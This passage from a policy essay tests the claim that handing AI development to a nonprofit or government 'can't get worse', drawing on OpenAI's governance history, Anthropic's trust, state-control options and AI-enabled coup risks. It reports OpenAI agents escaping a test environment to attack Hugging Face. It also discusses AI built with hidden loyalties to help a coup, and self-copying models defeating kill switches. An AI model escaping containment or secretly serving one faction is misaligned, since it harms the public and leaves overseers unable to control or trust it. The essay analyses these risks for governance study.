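One extra death per 1,000 patients matters a lot across a country, and the result fits Hansmann's theory. But nobody assigned the patients to hospitals at random, and the lower end of the interval is so close to 1 that a small uncorrected difference between the two groups of patients could explain the whole effect. Naylor (2002), in *Your money and/or your life?*, notes that the pooled studies measured short-term deaths among elderly patients, so the result may not hold for other patients or other kinds of care.

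An average difference of 2% is compatible with many nonprofit hospitals doing worse than many for-profit ones, so "can't be worse" would be the wrong conclusion even for hospitals. The result is harder still to apply to AI, because the study measured a common harm in a mature, regulated industry, whereas the case for a handover depends on rare and possibly irreversible harms in a new one. Inspectors can also close a bad hospital while thousands of others stay open.

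### Adding a developer and replacing one

In an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, later a court exhibit, Sam Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people who built it received "startup-like compensation" if it worked. OpenAI launched that December.

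Altman's reasoning is close to "it can't get worse", since he also treats the technology as inevitable and asks only who should build it. But founding OpenAI added another developer without taking control away from Google, which kept its AI laboratory, DeepMind.

Suppose Google alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a nonprofit would have a 6% chance. If the nonprofit replaces Google, the risk falls to 6%. If both build advanced AI and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe rises to about 15% (1 − 0.9 × 0.94), even though the nonprofit is safer than Google. To bring the total back below 10%, the nonprofit would have to reduce Google's own risk to about 4%, for instance by sharing safety research or setting a good example.

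The founders' plan makes more sense if only the first developer to succeed matters. If the nonprofit has an even chance of winning, and the winner prevents everyone else from building a rival system, the risk is the average of 10% and 6%, which is 8%. But the winner would then have extraordinary power, and the founders soon began to worry about which of them would have it.

### The 2017 emails and the profit-making arm

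By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, both co-founders. He warned that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The email is now another court exhibit.

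Sutskever reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever shared this fear, so he thought it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

The emails come from a negotiation, in which people have reasons to exaggerate, and litigants later chose which ones to publish. They are still strong evidence against the idea that a nonprofit couldn't do worse than a company. Less than two years after founding a charity to benefit humanity, its leaders thought one of them might end up ruling the world through it.

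Musk left the board in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who knew the people concerned with AI risk at the time, recalled that OpenAI first asked charities to pay for computing power and turned to investors only after that failed. The nondistribution constraint still applied to the nonprofit, but the investors and employees it depended on now expected a share of the profits.

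### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

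The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a nonprofit board would handle a dangerous model, but better evidence about the limits of legal control. The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone stay and work for his successor.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if the charity insisted on its mission, all its employees would move to a new company, and the charity would be left with no money or influence. Another replied that the charity would keep the intellectual property, customers and income, which the staff could not easily replace. The second commenter is probably right about a board that only wants to stop a project, since it needs little help to block a model's release, but a board that wants to build a safer model needs the staff.

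### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the plan, and after long negotiations they accepted a different one in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, compares the three structures roughly as follows.

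| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the company | Nothing | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But investors' returns are no longer capped.

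The foundation's control of the company depends on its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the foundation holds these shares, only it can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

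Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. It could also give up control, because the memorandum leaves that decision to the foundation's directors, who must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Anyone who supported a handover because they trusted the foundation would also have to trust its future directors.

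There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the delays happened.

The same review found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time directors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee before the attack. The committee's power to halt a release was also of little use, because the models did the damage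 before OpenAI released them.

Almost the same people run both organisations. Delaware required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). By late 2026 there were two out of 11, Kolter and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring. The review also cites trial documents showing that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Through such holdings, people who run a nonprofit can profit from its business without receiving any of its surplus, though holding the shares doesn't prove that the three influenced the contract for their own benefit.

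ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over a series of incidents and accused it of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that accusation yet. If it is true, nonprofit control did not prevent the behaviour that critics expect from ordinary companies.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

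On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Jurors were to skip that question if they found the claim late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. When the commentary appeared, the court had not ruled on his request, the parties were in mediation, and his antitrust claims were continuing.

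So no court has decided how far a charity that builds AI may turn into a business. The case also shows how hard it is to enforce a promise to benefit humanity. The plaintiff, one of the richest people in the world, had helped write the promise but lost because of a deadline. Most people could not have brought the case at all.

### Whether founding OpenAI sped up the race

OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor, and its former employees and cofounders later started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and investment in AI grew enormously. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who recalled the early fundraising thought the most careful people working on AI risk had opposed OpenAI's founding.

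Google might have built similar systems anyway, since its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI may therefore have brought the race forward by a few years without being its only cause.

OpenAI also did important safety research. In 2017 Christiano, then at OpenAI, led work on training AI systems on human judgements about which behaviour is better. Developers later used the method to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to assist with crimes. It also made chatbots much easier to sell, so the research probably both improved safety and sped up the race. Researchers at DeepMind took part, so the work did not require a nonprofit.

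OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. Few ordinary companies would make such a promise. But OpenAI has never had to keep it, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it is still committed to the promise.

The case for openness is weaker. OpenAI published much of its early code and research, but Sutskever told Musk in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size and how OpenAI trained it. ChatGPT let the public and governments see what the technology could do, but a for-profit company could have released it just as easily.

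The evidence that OpenAI sped up the race is stronger than the evidence that its nonprofit status made AI safer. The new competitors and the reaction to ChatGPT are easy to trace to OpenAI, but it is unclear how much its main contributions to safety depended on its legal form. This is a reason for caution about founding another nonprofit developer. It applies less to a nonprofit taking over an existing project, if the number of developers stays the same.

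### Anthropic's trust and LawZero

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its shares began trading in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to give people without a financial interest some control over a profit-making company. The trust has places for five trustees, who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker explains that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

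The trustees are more clearly separate from the business than OpenAI's overlapping boards. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. If the trust's directors ever dismissed the founders, they might face a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

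LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, avoids some of these pressures by attempting something different. It aims to develop a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check the actions of other AI systems and block dangerous ones. LawZero had no investors expecting a return, so the nondistribution constraint could work as Hansmann described. But OpenAI raised about 4,000 times LawZero's starting budget in March 2026, and LawZero can't require any company to use what it builds.

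## What government control adds and what it removes

Unlike a nonprofit, a government can forbid rival projects, seize a company's property and call on an army. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff stay or stop competitors from catching up. A state could at least stop the competitors within its borders. The same powers would make a bad government much harder to resist than a bad board. The form of the handover determines how many of these powers are involved.

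### Six forms of state control

The mildest form of government control is a minority stake in a company. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that the public could have "a partnership in this revolution". When TIME later asked him about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel, which bought about 9.9% of the shares but no seat on the board. A stake on those terms would bring almost no control. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5% stake by July, while a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks. A golden share would cost the state less and give it more power. In Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI*, such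 shares would let governments veto decisions that threaten public safety.

A government can also direct a company without owning any of it. The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman mentions, lets a president impose contracts on firms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the act also covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president might therefore reserve the computing power needed to train a frontier model for a government project, so that nobody else could train one, without nationalising any company. It is uncertain whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In February 2026, the Department of War threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

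In a public-private partnership, the state and the companies share the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes one between the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, attract more investment depending on the results, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The arrangement in late 2026 is much looser. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security, but each company still runs its own models.

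Nationalisation goes further, because the state becomes the owner. Anthropic alone is worth about $1.6 trillion, according to Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, so taking over the riskiest companies would cost trillions of dollars unless the state paid the present owners nothing, as Ackerman proposes. As of late 2026, nationalisation is still only a proposal.

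A centralised project is the only organisation that trains the most capable AI in a country or alliance, and it is usually state-led. Nationalising one company wouldn't create such a project, because its rivals could keep training their own models. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Two years later, competing companies still train the most capable American models.

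Several governments could also run a project together. In the autumn of 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he could accept either an independent global authority over AI companies or a joint global laboratory that did all the research and released all the products. He said it would be terrible if one company's AI let it eliminate its competitors, according to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a Romanian report. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, considers the UN the obvious body to bring countries together on global standards. Standards are a form of regulation, and of these plans only the joint laboratory would transfer control.

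### What a state could do better

Supporters of state control usually argue first that it is more legitimate, because voters can remove an elected government but not a company's chief executive. Belfield claims that a partnership of allied states would be more legitimate, more secure, safer, more peaceful and harder to misuse than a project run by large companies or by a single state. His argument therefore favors control by several governments over control by one.

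A state may also be better than a company at preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The think tank RAND defines five levels of security for weights. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached even the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Keeping out a hostile state would take the fourth or fifth. Hastings-Woodhouse cites another RAND finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help. But a government can provide this help without taking over the companies.

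A state can stop a race among the firms in its territory by making them all pause together, which is harder for a company to do. Its power abroad depends on agreements or on control of the chip supply. Belfield would ban exports of advanced chips to countries that failed international inspections. Like Aguirre, he relies on the fact that only a few companies make these chips.

Even this power doesn't require a handover. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democratic and one Republican congressman, would require companies to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models in an emergency. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told reporters that nothing yet guarantees such a switch would work, especially against a model that had copied itself onto other machines. A government that owned the model would face the same technical problem.

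A state agency, like a nonprofit, has no shareholders to please, but governments have other reasons to hurry, such as military advantage. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic supported proposals to slow development of the most capable models. Trump rejected them because of competition with China, saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". The executives may not have meant what they said, and their companies continued to compete. Still, giving the American government control that month would have put the side that openly opposed slowing down in charge.

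### When the regulator runs the project

The state can restrain a company that misuses AI through inspectors, prosecutors and, as a last resort, armed police. If the state controls the AI, those officials answer to the people they are supposed to restrain, or share their superiors.

This can make a more trustworthy controller more dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company would try something disastrous, and regulators would stop 70% of such attempts. The chance of disaster is then 3%. Suppose a government has only a 6% chance of trying, but nobody outside it can regulate it, and its internal checks would stop only 40% of attempts. The chance of disaster is then 3.6%. These numbers are invented, and better checks could reverse the result. But comparing the intentions of companies and governments isn't enough, because a handover also changes who can stop a disastrous attempt.

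Adam Thierer opposes state control for a more general reason. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications, eventually leads to calls for far-reaching political control, and he treats AI as the latest example. He says the reasons given are always safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth.

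A familiar argument may still be right this time. Kim gives a case in which public control seems to have worked well. In 1921, Henry Ford offered to buy government factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, and lease the dam there. Congress turned him down, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body, later took charge of the region's power. Kim thinks its long-distance transmission lines and limits on electricity prices helped the economy grow. But the most serious danger of state control over advanced AI is that a government could use it to replace the army or cancel an election. Nobody could do that with a dam, so neither Kim's history nor Thierer's covers this danger.

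### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison of centralised and dispersed development is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who call it a rough research note. It compares one project with several, whether or not a government owns them, though Hadshar and Davidson expect any single project to work closely with the US government.

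First, a single Western project would face less pressure to neglect safety to beat a Western rival. The difference might be small, since teams within the project could still compete and regulation could also reduce racing between companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

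The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Putting all the West's AI chips into one project could speed it up and lengthen its lead, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous point. But China might respond by centralising too. If merging the companies extended an American lead from 12 months to 18, and centralising then gained China nine months, the American lead would be nine months, shorter than before the merger. A single project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find a pause politically impossible even with a long lead.

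The second factor is security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. If it became very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralisation to protect models from weaker thieves more reliably than from China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

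The third factor is concentration of power, which they expect a single project to make worse. It would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Companies that compete for customers have to offer them good AI, but a single project could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else much weaker. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other.

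Good design could reduce this danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also bar the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertisements or investing in the media. But a single project would sell access only as long as its rules required it, whereas competing firms have to sell access to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed nearly strong enough, and they ask what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring its checks and balances.

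Their best guess is that centralisation would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They are surer that nobody should be confident it would be good overall. This directly challenges "it can't get worse", because it implies that one kind of handover might well make things worse. Their conclusion depends heavily on their view that governments can regulate competing companies effectively. Someone who thinks regulation will fail has more reason to accept a single project.

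### How loyal AI could help a coup

Soldiers, police and officials can stop a coup by refusing illegal orders, and they can also warn the victims or tell a journalist. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI loyal to the coup's leaders could replace these people.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI systems replace 90 of them, that chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. These figures are only an illustration, because real soldiers watch what others do and so don't decide independently. But replacing people with obedient AI could make a plot that was almost certain to fail likely to succeed, even if the remaining people are no more willing to take part.

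Even in a country with several AI companies, one of them could build an AI that secretly obeyed its chief executive. Hadshar and Davidson think this would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could find it. A single project could also keep its most capable systems away from everyone else. Unlike a company's founder, a head of government would also have legal command of the armed forces.

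Some safeguards follow from how such a coup would work. Developers could train military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as human soldiers should. Several independent teams could search each system for hidden loyalties before anyone used it. Courts, legislators and opposition parties could have access to AI as capable as the president's, to detect a plot and defend themselves. A law could require a minimum number of people to approve any use of armed machines inside the country.

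These measures are weakest when the government itself is the threat. A president planning a coup could replace the inspectors or order engineers to retrain an AI that refused to help. So before the government gained control, the safeguards would have to be in place and run by people the president can't dismiss.

### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. She warns that a careless one might damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features:

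- Information escalation: staff report dangerous capabilities quickly to the project's leaders and have a protected way to disagree.
- Pause protocols: work stops at risk levels set in advance, and both leaders and technical staff can call an emergency halt.
- Board oversight: experts with legal authority from Congress approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model.
- Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks how the project manages risks, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
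- A geopolitics division: specialists follow other countries' progress and plan for crises, including theft, military threats and attempts to seize power from within.
- A verification project: engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- An automated research plan: the board limits what AI systems may do when they help to build their successors.

The first feature is the most detailed. Teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. In an emergency, they could use something like CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, around 1959, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed on safety grounds could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them.

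A fast alarm would help if the project's leaders wanted to avoid an accident and didn't know one was coming. It would help much less if the leaders were the danger, because the reports would go to the board and officials chosen from the executive branch. The board would be a stronger check, since its powers would come from Congress, but the president would still command the people who enforced its decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse also advises the project to stay willing to give up building AGI quickly if it can't do so safely, which may be difficult for an organisation whose purpose is to build AGI first.

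### An international project

A project that several governments run together would have outside checks that a national one lacks. If the American president tried to take it over, the other members would have their own engineers and data centres and a strong reason to object. Countries that share in the benefits would also have less reason to race. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that William MacAskill of Forethought prefers as a model, shows that a powerful country may agree to join such a body. The United States began with more than half of the votes, which made joining attractive but gave the other members less power to restrain it.

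How well the checks worked would depend on where the computers were and who could switch them off. If all the data centres were in one country, its government could seize them despite the treaty. A project that included all the major powers would end much of the racing, but if a small group captured it, there would be no rival outside to resist. Belfield proposes beginning with the United States and its allies, and seeking agreements with adversaries at the end. His project would therefore compete with China at first, and might drive China to race harder, as Hadshar and Davidson fear an American project would.

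### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US military gives some evidence of what one government wants from advanced AI. The military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive named two uses the company would not allow.

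One was mass surveillance of Americans. The government can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and Amodei wrote that AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that countries might one day need these weapons, but thought current AI was too unreliable for them.

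The Pentagon would only work with companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the limits, and to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security. He pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is essential and the second that it is dangerous. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either restricted purpose.

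Anthropic refused, and the government applied the label. It also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on non-military work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that the government had broken the law it relied on and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

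In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". The majority decided the government didn't need to show bad intent. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges considered it reasonable for the department to fear that soldiers might die if an AI refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

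The government's supporters have a serious answer to Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the people must decide how the country fights. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy. Nobody elected Amodei, and another company's executives might impose limits that most voters would hate.

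Amodei agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says it may choose other suppliers. The two sides disagree about whether a company may refuse to sell its product for certain uses, and whether the government may punish it for refusing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in November that Anthropic also forbade using Claude to manage battles and develop weapons, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is longer than the two exceptions Amodei gave in February, so the two sides also disagree about what Anthropic refused.

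The dispute shows that a government can want fewer limits on AI than the company that makes it, though not that the Pentagon would watch all Americans or let machines choose whom to kill. A handover to the Department of War in early 2026 would have removed two restrictions the department was trying to get rid of. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because much of the surveillance Amodei described is already legal, and a government with enough support can change the law.

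Company staff can also object. More than 100 Google employees asked their chief scientist for similar limits on military use, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). A centralised project would leave employees who object with no rival AI company to move to.

The Washington ruling also shows a problem with guarding against coups by building AI that refuses unlawful orders. Such an AI will sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake, and a military may reasonably regard that as a danger. But if the military insists on an AI that never refuses orders during a battle, that AI will also obey orders during a coup, unless its developers can make it tell the two apart.

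### Governments with and without working courts and elections

People who say that a government could do no worse rarely specify which government. Anthropic defied the US military, won in one court, lost in another and went public while the second case continued. It had the support of 149 former judges, as well as employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In a country whose ruler can dismiss judges at will, a company in the same position would probably have given in, and executives who refused might have gone to prison.

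American courts offer limited protection, though. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in how the military gets vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts often defer to governments in wartime, and governments would be most tempted to use advanced AI without restraint in an emergency.

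Elections let people correct a mistake that the courts allow, but they also mean that nobody can know who will control the AI later. A handover gives control to an office, which may later be held by people whom the handover's supporters distrust. Suppose each four-year term carries a 2% chance that the president permanently escapes the control of courts and voters. Over ten terms, the chance of this happening is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). Advanced AI could raise this risk by making a coup easier, or lower it if courts and legislators had good AI of their own.

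A government without working courts or elections is already at the end of that process. It might still use AI well, since some autocrats have ruled decently, but its subjects would have no peaceful way to correct it if it didn't. The ruler's character would matter far more than in a democracy.

Chinese companies also build advanced AI, so anyone who thinks no controller could be worse than a company would have to accept a handover to the Chinese Communist Party as readily as one to an elected government. Most Western supporters of a handover would not, and many want a national project to keep China from winning the AI race. Hadshar and Davidson ask whether the United States should accept a higher risk of becoming a dictatorship for a better chance of beating China, and find the question very hard. If the winning American project also ended free elections, much of the reason for wanting America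 to win would be gone.

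## What a sound version would have to show

Whether to accept a higher risk of dictatorship for a better chance of avoiding some other disaster is a question about amounts, and "it can't get worse" contains no amounts. A defender of a handover could replace it with a claim that evidence might refute, such as "this controller would do better on average than whatever would happen otherwise". To support that claim, the defender has to describe:

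- The controller: a named body with its actual rules, including who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them and who can stop a project.
- The baseline: a race, regulation, a halt or some mixture of these.
- The outcomes: the main ways things could turn out in each case, with rough probabilities. These have to include the lower tail, which is the worst and usually least likely part of the range.
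- The badness of the tail: how much worse than extinction those outcomes are, if they are worse at all.
- The chance of correction: whether anyone could remove the controller or undo its mistakes.

Naming the controller is difficult because the body officially in charge may not make the decisions. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* imagines a US government that merges all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, company systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, so the executives get their way without seizing the council. In this scenario, supporting the handover to reduce the companies' power would have increased it.

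An elected government may also change after a handover. The V-Dem Institute (2026), which tracks democracy worldwide, reports that nearly a quarter of nations were becoming less democratic in 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy. But Hadshar notes that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship.

### The break-even formula

In the invented example with three outcomes, extinction was worth 0, a good future 100 and lasting tyranny −100. Now let a good future be worth G and lasting tyranny −L. The expected value of an option is its chance of a good future times G, minus its chance of tyranny times L. Extinction drops out because it is worth 0. The handover therefore has the higher expected value when:

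(rise in the chance of a good future) × G > (rise in the chance of tyranny) × L

In the example, government control raises the chance of a good future from 50% to 60% and the chance of tyranny from zero to 10%. Both rise by 10 percentage points, so if G is 100, the break-even value of L is also 100. If extinction is certain under the companies, government control raises the chance of a good future by 60 points and the chance of tyranny by 10, so the break-even value of L is 600.

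"It can't get worse" leaves out L, and the decision depends on it. One way to find your own L is to imagine a gamble between a good future and tyranny, and ask how likely the good future must be before you would take the gamble over certain extinction. If L is 100, an even chance of each is exactly as good as extinction. If L is 600, you would need a six-in-seven chance of the good future, because 6/7 × 100 equals 1/7 × 600. Someone who would demand better odds than six in seven should refuse the handover even if the companies are certain to kill everyone.

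History gives only a rough idea of the size of L. *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum overview, estimates that totalitarian regimes caused more than 100 million deaths in the 20th century and notes that such regimes could do more harm the longer they last. But those regimes ruled only part of the world, and most have ended. If people under a lasting tyranny would still have lives worth living, L is below zero and the handover in the example passes easily.

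The result also depends on the chance of correction. Suppose people could overthrow half of the tyrannies and go on to a good future. Under the government, the chance of lasting tyranny falls to 5% and the chance of a good future rises to 65%. The break-even L is then 300 instead of 100, compared with the companies' original prospects. A handover that raised the chance of a good future without adding to the risk of tyranny would pass at any value of L.

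### Published estimates of lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan is one of the few people to have directly estimated the risk of lasting global totalitarianism. In a book chapter he quotes in Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That is about 0.5% per century if the risk is the same in every century. Caplan admitted that his answer involved guesswork.

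Caplan argues that a totalitarian state has to find new leaders who will keep the system going (summarised in Econlib, 2005). As long as freer countries exist, it also has to expose those future leaders to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals. He therefore considers the greatest dangers to be technology that solves this succession problem and movement towards a world government. We can use historical reasoning like this to identify what would raise the risk, but not to determine whether the risk is 5%, 1% or 20%. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the risk as much lower than Caplan's figure.

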